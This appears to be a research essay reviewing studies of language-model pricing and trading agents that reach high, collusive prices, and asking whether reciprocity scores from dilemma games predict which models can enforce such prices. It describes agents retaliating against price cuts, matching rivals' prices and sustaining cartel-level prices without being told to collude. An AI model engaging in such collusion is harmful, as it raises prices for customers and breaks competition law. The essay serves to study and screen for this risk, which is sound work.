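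The punishment rule explains much of this. The traders were to punish whenever the total exceeded the agreed level by more than one standard deviation of the random orders. If both traders comply, random orders alone push the total over that line about 16 per cent of the time. If one cheats by placing its most profitable order, the total crosses the line about 33 per cent of the time, averaged over the asset values at which there is anything to trade. Crossing the line is therefore only weak evidence of cheating, since it is about twice as likely when one trader cheats as when both comply. Punishment also raises the total, which makes another round of punishment more likely. The traders were willing to retaliate and had instructions to do so, but their information was too poor for retaliation to work.

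### What GPT-4's prices can show

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2026) drew attention to language models as pricing agents. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, the study paired copies of GPT-4 in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent saw both firms' prices for the last 100 periods and its own plans from the previous period. Fish and colleagues compared two prompts. In both, they told the agents to maximise long-run profit. In one, they also warned the agents not to undermine profitability, and in the other they encouraged them to explore and mentioned that undercutting a competitor can increase sales.

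They ran 21 sessions of 300 periods with each prompt. Both prompts led to prices above the Nash level, and the first often led to profits close to a monopolist's. Neither prompt included instructions to collude or retaliate.

Fish and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that fear of punishment kept prices up. First, the agents' plans often mentioned avoiding a price war. Second, when the researchers went back to an earlier point in a finished session, replaced an agent's plans with text about avoiding a price war and ran it again, the agent set a higher price. This is good evidence that the idea of retaliation can deter GPT-4. It doesn't establish whether the rival would retaliate, and as the agents trained against tit-for-tat show, two firms can both be deterred even when neither would punish the other.

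The second is a regression, which estimates how an agent's price depends on its own last price and its rival's. GPT-4 tended to charge less after its rival had charged less. A firm that punishes price cuts would show this pattern, but so would one that only tries to maximize this month's profit. Tran and Yu found the same pattern, with a coefficient of 0.21, in a model they had told to ignore the future. They also point out that the regression can't distinguish their two kinds of trained agent. Both charge twice their cost in nearly every period, so their prices change too rarely to estimate a response.

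Price matching can also be strong when prices aren't especially high. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The two firms' prices moved together more closely than GPT-4's had, yet many sessions ended closer to the Nash price than to the monopoly price. With the second prompt, the average price was below the Nash price.

Fish and colleagues showed that GPT-4 agents can reach high prices without being told to collude, and that the agents' written plans influence what they charge. They didn't force one agent to cut its price and measure whether its rival's response made the cut unprofitable, so we don't know whether the agents were enforcing those high prices.

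### High prices that nobody enforces

Firms can also reach high prices through errors in what they learn about each other. In *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, Cho and Williams (2024) built a model in which punishment is impossible because neither firm cares about the future. Suppose two firms have no costs, and each sells 12 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. The Nash price is 4, at which each firm earns 32. If both charged 6, each would earn 36.

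A firm that takes its rival's price of 4 as given will also charge 4. But if it believes that its rival always charges the same price as it does, it expects to sell 12 minus its price, and its most profitable price is 6. This is the cartel price, and the firm will charge it even if it cares only about this period's profit.

Cho and Williams's firms can come to hold this belief by accident. Each firm uses past prices to estimate how its rival's price moves with its own. Small, independent random shocks affect both prices, and occasionally the shocks move in the same direction for a while. Each firm then infers that the other follows its price increases, so raising its price looks more profitable. When both firms raise their prices, each sees the other's price rise with its own, which seems to confirm the inference, and prices climb quickly to the cartel level. There the correlation disappears,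 and further random shocks bring prices back down.

A price chart of this market would look much like one from Green and Porter's model, with periods of high prices that break down and later return, even though no firm is punishing or forgiving another.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, describe a related mechanism in programs that learn by trial and error and have no memory of past prices, so they can't punish a rival for what it charged earlier. But each program's estimate of how well a price works depends on what the other was charging at the time. Errors in their estimates therefore become correlated, and if the programs experiment too little, they can settle on high prices. Cho and Williams stress that the two mechanisms differ. In theirs, prices always drift back to the Nash level and the high-price episodes recur, while Banchio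 and Mantegazza's programs can stay at high prices.

If gaps in what the programs learn keep prices high, filling the gaps should bring prices down. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes studied programs designed to maximize only current profit. When these programs also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged, prices fell to the competitive level.

Other agents follow a fixed rule. Frick mentions that another common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, reached more than 80 per cent of the possible profit gain within about 5,000 periods by charging high prices whatever its rival did. Judged by profit alone, it would look far more collusive than the algorithm that learned to punish.

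Tran and Yu test for fixed rules by changing the scale of prices. If every cost and price in a market is ten times as high, firms in equilibrium should charge ten times as much, whether they are colluding or competing. Qwen3-0.6B agents that had trained against copies of themselves learned a fixed markup. They always added 0.50 to their cost, which looked like sensible competition because the Nash markup was 0.47. They still added about 0.50 after Tran and Yu multiplied the prices by ten, which raised the Nash markup to 4.73.

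In the trading game, a similar habit looked like collusion. Two copies of the model learned to order a quantity equal to the asset's value. When there were many random orders, this earned them profits as high as a cartel's, but when there were fewer, it meant they traded more aggressively than at the Nash equilibrium. Neither copy responded when the other was forced to cheat, and each ordered just as much when trading alone.

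### What enforcement needs

These experiments fit the earlier argument about equilibrium. High prices can last without any of the three parts as long as no firm discovers that it could earn more by charging less. To enforce high prices, a rival must respond to a price cut in a way that makes the cut unprofitable.

Tran and Yu's agents enforced their prices by copying the last price they had seen, which doesn't require judging whether a rival has cheated. Forgiveness also played little part. In the four pairs that enforced their prices, between 77 and 100 per cent of the cut was still in place eight periods later. Either agent would have followed a price rise, but neither made one. Most of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's programs returned to high prices within about five periods, but a price cut could still be profitable. A quick recovery after a price cut therefore doesn't reliably show whether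 firms are enforcing their prices.

High prices that no firm enforces could still harm customers for a long time. To discover that undercutting is profitable, a firm would have to keep its price low long enough to see the extra profit and realise that its rival wasn't going to respond. Many pricing programs experiment less as they learn, so the longer they have been charging high prices, the less likely they are to find this out. A new competitor or a change of software could end the arrangement without anyone intending to cheat, as happened when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs that had not trained together.

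## Do scores from game tests predict collusive capacity?

A forced-deviation test needs a simulated market and many runs. Dilemma games are far cheaper, and Affonso ran nearly 52,000 of them with 25 models for about 1,950 dollars. If dilemma scores showed which models make price cuts unprofitable, a developer or competition authority could screen pricing agents cheaply.

### From a test score to a deterrent

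In the pricing game, keeping the high price costs a firm c = 4, whatever its rival does, and gives the rival B = 8. Suppose a firm's rival is a model that keeps its price high with probability x after the firm kept its price high, and with probability y after the firm cut its price.

If the firm keeps its price high today, it gives up c. In return, the model keeps its price high tomorrow with probability x instead of y, which is worth (x − y)B to the firm tomorrow and δ(x − y)B today. The effect ends there, because the model's later moves depend on what the firm does later. So the firm has no reason to cut its price as long as

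δ(x − y)B ≥ c.

The gap x − y is the reciprocity measure from the first section. The values of x and y are Affonso's two conditional cooperation rates, and the table shows how large B must be relative to c before each model would deter a rival with a discount factor of 0.95.

| Model | Overall cooperation (%) | x − y | Smallest B/c that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 0.883 | 1.19 |
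| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8 | 0.833 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3 | 0.489 | 2.15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8 | 0.634 | 1.66 |
| Ministral 14B | 37.5 | 0.242 | 4.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 0.624 | 1.69 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 0.011 | 96 |

Affonso calls Claude Opus 4.6 a strict reciprocator and Gemini 3 Flash a grudge-holder, but the two models deter almost equally well. In the pricing game B/c is 2, so a model needs a gap of at least 0.53. Thirteen of the 25 models have a gap that large, including all six from Anthropic.

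The overall cooperation rate is a less reliable guide. Ministral 14B and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperate about equally often, but Ministral needs a B/c more than twice as high. A model that always cooperated would score 100 per cent but deter nobody. None of the 25 models comes close to that, so in this group the cooperation rate and the gap still have a correlation of about 0.91. That will make it hard to tell which of the two predicts collusive capacity.

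The calculation assumes that the model reacts only to its rival's last move, so it can be badly wrong for a player with a longer memory. Grim trigger scored 25 and 0 per cent against the partner that defected once, so the formula would require a B/c of 4.2 for deterrence. But grim trigger deters at 1.05, the same as tit-for-tat, because the rival loses all future cooperation, not just one round. A model that holds grudges may therefore deter better than the formula predicts from its scores.

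The rates also pool ten different games, which can create or hide a gap, as LLaMA's score showed. In several of those games, how much a player gives up by cooperating depends on what the partner does. The models could see every move.

### What each part should predict

If the formula is roughly right, the gap should predict whether price cuts pay when prices are visible. Hidden prices bring in detection. Suppose the model suspects a cut with probability q when its rival has cut and with probability p when it hasn't, and then acts as if it had seen the move. A cut now lowers the chance that the model keeps its price high by only (x − y)(q − p), and the condition becomes

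δ(x − y)(q − p)B ≥ c.

To deter price cuts in the pricing game, Claude Opus 4.6 would have to catch them at a rate at least 60 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. Catching 90 per cent of cuts with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent would be enough, but catching 50 per cent with a rate of 5 per cent would fall short. A more severe punishment could make up for that shortfall.

Deterrence depends on the product of the detection and retaliation scores, so it is zero if either score is zero, and an average of the two would be misleading. Suppose one agent has a detection score (q − p) of 0.9 and a retaliation gap of 0.1, and another has 0.5 on both. Both agents average 0.5, but their products are 0.09 and 0.25, so the first needs a B/c of about 12 and the second about 4.

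Forgiveness should predict how much profit survives mistakes and false alarms. In this simple model, leniency and forgiveness are both part of y, the chance of cooperating after a defection. Suppose two copies of a model play each other for a long time, and each failure to cooperate is an accident. They will end up cooperating in a share y/(1 − x + y) of rounds. That is 38 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, so the two models that deter equally well differ greatly in how well they recover. (The 38 per cent rests on eight cooperative moves after 179 defections. Sampling error alone would allow anything from about 24 to 54 per cent.)

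More forgiveness helps a cartel only up to a point, as does a longer price war. In the pricing game, a pair that cooperates 38 per cent of the time averages 7.5 per period. If Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after 40 per cent of defections instead of 4.5 per cent, the pair would cooperate 85 per cent of the time and average 9.4. Above 40 per cent, the gap between its cooperation rates after cooperation and after defection would be too small, and cutting prices would be profitable. So a study that looked for a straight-line relationship between forgiveness and cartel profits might find none even if the theory were correct.

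### Models with both kinds of score

No published study appears to have scored the same models in both dilemmas and a pricing market. CoopEval comes close because one of its four dilemmas is an undercutting game, but it reports how often models cooperate, not whether undercutting is profitable. The alternative is to look for models that appear in separate studies of each.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested four cheap models from four companies in markets with four sellers, where the Nash price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. Each market had four copies of one model, two copies each of two models, or one copy of all four. Lee ran each of the eleven combinations 20 times for 200 periods and scored profits in the last 50 periods on a scale where 0 is the Nash level and 1 the monopoly level. Two of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano, are also in Affonso's table.

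In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026; a different Lee) measured nine models on the same scale in markets with two or three sellers. Two of those models have dilemma scores.

| Model | x − y in dilemmas | Lee, four sellers | Lee and Park, two sellers | Lee and Park, three sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.80 | – | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
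| GPT-5 Nano | 0.01 | −0.15 | – | – |

In both studies the model with the larger gap earned more, as the theory predicts. But both results would match the prediction by chance one time in four, and each is weaker evidence than it first appears.

GPT-5 Nano's markets had the highest average price in the study, 2.62, which was far enough above the monopoly price to drive customers away, so its negative score doesn't mean that it competed. Claude Haiku 4.5's markets averaged 1.91, which ranks it below GPT-5 Nano by price, though it ranks above it by profit.

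Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead over Haiku is also uncertain with three sellers. Lee and Park ran each model three times with each of two prompts, and Haiku scored higher than Sonnet (0.35 to 0.31) with the prompt saying that a lower price may increase sales.

The gap between Haiku's scores in the two studies is larger than the gap between Haiku and Sonnet. Haiku scored 0.79 with four sellers in one study and 0.19 with three in the other, although more sellers should make collusion harder. In Lee's market, the agents saw the last 20 periods and kept short notes. Lee and Park showed them the previous period's prices and their own total profit, and averaged profits over the whole run instead of the end. Any of these differences might have affected the scores. Bichler and colleagues also found that results depend on how a firm sets up its agent, and conclude that auditors need to examine the setup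 as well as the prompt and the model.

Lee's data also show how often a model lowered its price in the period after a fresh undercut, which is closer to retaliation. A fresh undercut is the first period in which a rival priced at least a cent below the model. After period 30, Haiku did this following 18 per cent of fresh undercuts and GPT-5 Nano following 30 per cent. In Affonso's dilemmas, Haiku defected after 95 per cent of defections and distinguished sharply between the two kinds of partner, while GPT-5 Nano hardly distinguished between them.

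The figures lack a baseline, so the apparent reversal may not be real. After period 30, Haiku changed its price in only 3 per cent of periods, so 18 per cent is a clear reaction. GPT-5 Nano changed its price in 23 per cent of periods anyway, so some of its 30 per cent must be ordinary drift. Lee also didn't force the undercuts, so the two models may have faced different ones. Still, Haiku's near-certain retaliation in dilemmas doesn't seem to carry over to small price cuts.

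Lee and Park tested for reactions differently, by checking whether one seller's past prices helped predict another's. With three GPT-5 sellers, all six possible predictive links appeared in five of six runs. In an example run with three Claude Sonnet 4.5 sellers, only one link appeared, although Sonnet earned more than GPT-5 on average. Perhaps Sonnet wouldn't have punished a price cut, or perhaps prices were so steady that it had nothing to react to.

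### What the three parts leave out

Besides detection, retaliation and forgiveness, at least four other things matter.

The discount factor in the formula measures the patience of the rival considering a price cut. Against a rival with a discount factor of 0.5, Claude Opus 4.6 needs a B/c of 2.27 instead of 1.19, and no longer deters cuts in the pricing game. Two agents with the same dilemma score can therefore differ in how easily others deter them. *EconEvals* (2025), a set of economic tests for language models, measures patience in 16 models, including seven in Affonso's table, so researchers could start accounting for patience now.

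**Finding a high price.** Affonso's prompt gives the models the payoffs, so they can work out which move is cooperative. Lee's sellers had to choose an opening price without knowing how demand depended on price. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for about 30 periods and mostly stopped moving, so a market's final price depended heavily on its opening price. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price stayed at 3.00 and the sellers earned less than half the Nash profit, while their notes described a stable cooperative equilibrium.

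GPT-5.2 had the opposite problem in Tran and Yu's market, where it matched price cuts in full but rarely reached cartel-like prices. Alongside its collusiveness test, EconEvals has a relevant measure of how well a model finds the most profitable price when it is the only seller.

Agents may also need to return to high prices after a price war. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, most language-model strategies resembled grim trigger, and play usually stayed competitive once cooperation had broken down. After long competition, one strategy got some opponents, but not others, to return to high prices by persistently charging high prices itself. A forgiveness score based on how a player responds when its partner resumes cooperating would not measure this ability, which requires a player to resume cooperating first.

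**Responding to threats.** A cartel member has to hold its own price and make others hold theirs. The agents that Tran and Yu trained against tit-for-tat did only the first. It is hard to tell from Affonso's results why a model cooperates. Anthropic's frontier models cooperated in every round with a partner that always cooperates. They might have done so to avoid retaliation, or without evaluating defection as an option. Because they never defected, nothing in the games showed them that this partner doesn't retaliate.

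*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that cooperation in a full pricing game is more sophisticated than in the prisoner's dilemma, because the prisoner's dilemma allows only one way to cooperate. In a pricing game, sellers have to settle on one of many possible high prices and decide how large a price cut warrants a response.

In Lee's markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. Both prices are far above the Nash price, so a game with only two moves would probably count both as cooperation. But by charging six cents less, each DeepSeek seller earned more than its Gemini rivals, by 28 per cent of the difference between monopoly and Nash profit. Slightly undercutting Gemini was safe because, after period 30, it responded to only 22 per cent of new undercuts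 across all its markets by cutting its own price.

Collusive capacity also depends on the partner, which no score for a single model can measure. Claude Haiku 4.5 sellers scored 0.95 when they shared a market with Gemini, 0.27 with DeepSeek and 0.25 with GPT-5 Nano. On average, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets, except for the market with one copy of each model, which averaged 0.02. Lee tested seven combinations, and most of their individual effects could be due to chance, but Haiku's scores vary too widely to treat 0.79 as a fixed property of the model.

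### An experiment that could settle it

The obvious study would be to give many models both a game test and a pricing test and see whether the scores correlate. The pricing test should force price cuts of several sizes and lengths and check whether any of them is profitable.

A study needs about 14 unrelated models to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.7 at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and about 29 to detect a correlation of 0.5. It needs more if the tests are imprecise. If repeating each test gave scores that correlated at only 0.7 with the first set, a true correlation of 0.7 would look like 0.49, and the study would need about 31 models.

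Dilemma scores may change with the format of the prompt. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma to be strategic and maximise their payoff. They wrote the instruction as plain prose, a bullet list or a table, with the same meaning. The change in format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, but another model's by only 1 point. A study testing whether dilemma scores predict collusive capacity would have to average results over several wordings of both the dilemma and market prompts.

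Related models are a harder problem. Affonso found that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size or generation does. Suppose 70 per cent of the variation in each score lies between developers. Affonso's 25 models from seven developers would then provide about as much information as 11 unrelated models. Testing 70 models from the same developers would raise that to only about 13, and the limit would be about 14 however many were tested.

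The gap also overlaps with general cooperativeness. Its correlation with the cooperation rate is 0.91, so only about 18 per cent of its variation is independent of that rate. This would make it hard to show, by surveying existing models, that reciprocity matters rather than general cooperativeness.

Researchers could avoid both problems by making the differences themselves. They would take an open model and train copies of it on dilemmas only, aiming for different combinations of x and y:

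| Copy trained to | x | y | Prediction with visible prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate always | high | high | Price cuts pay |
| Retaliate | high | near 0 | Cuts don't pay, but profits recover poorly from mistakes |
| Retaliate, with some leniency | high | about 0.3 | Cuts don't pay, and profits recover better |
| Defect always | low | low | Prices never rise |

The first two copies would differ only in how they treat a defector. If dilemma scores predict collusive capacity, cutting prices should lose money against the second copy but not the first. Because the copies start from the same model, the developer's influence would be the same in both. The researchers would need several starting models. They would also need several training runs for each copy, because Tran and Yu found that runs that look equally successful can produce different behaviour.

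Researchers testing this would first have to help every pair reach the same high price, so that a failure to find that price isn't mistaken for a failure to defend it. Next, with each copy's hits and false alarms already measured, they would hide prices and add noise to demand. To test recovery, they could lower one seller's sales without a price cut by its rival and record how much profit the pair loses before prices return. Pairing every copy with the same set of scripted rivals, as well as with itself, would separate the agent's behavior from its partner's.

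Open models also let researchers keep the files and use the same version in both tests. With a model that runs on a company's servers, they can't be sure that it hasn't changed in between. To check for such changes, Lee collected half of each set of runs on 16 September 2026 and half the next day, then compared them. Ten of the eleven combinations showed no significant difference. The eleventh, Gemini with GPT-5 Nano, scored 0.05 on the first day and 0.65 on the second, but one such result in eleven could easily be chance. Successive models from one company can differ a lot, though. Cooperation fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, so researchers would have to measure the score again for each new version.
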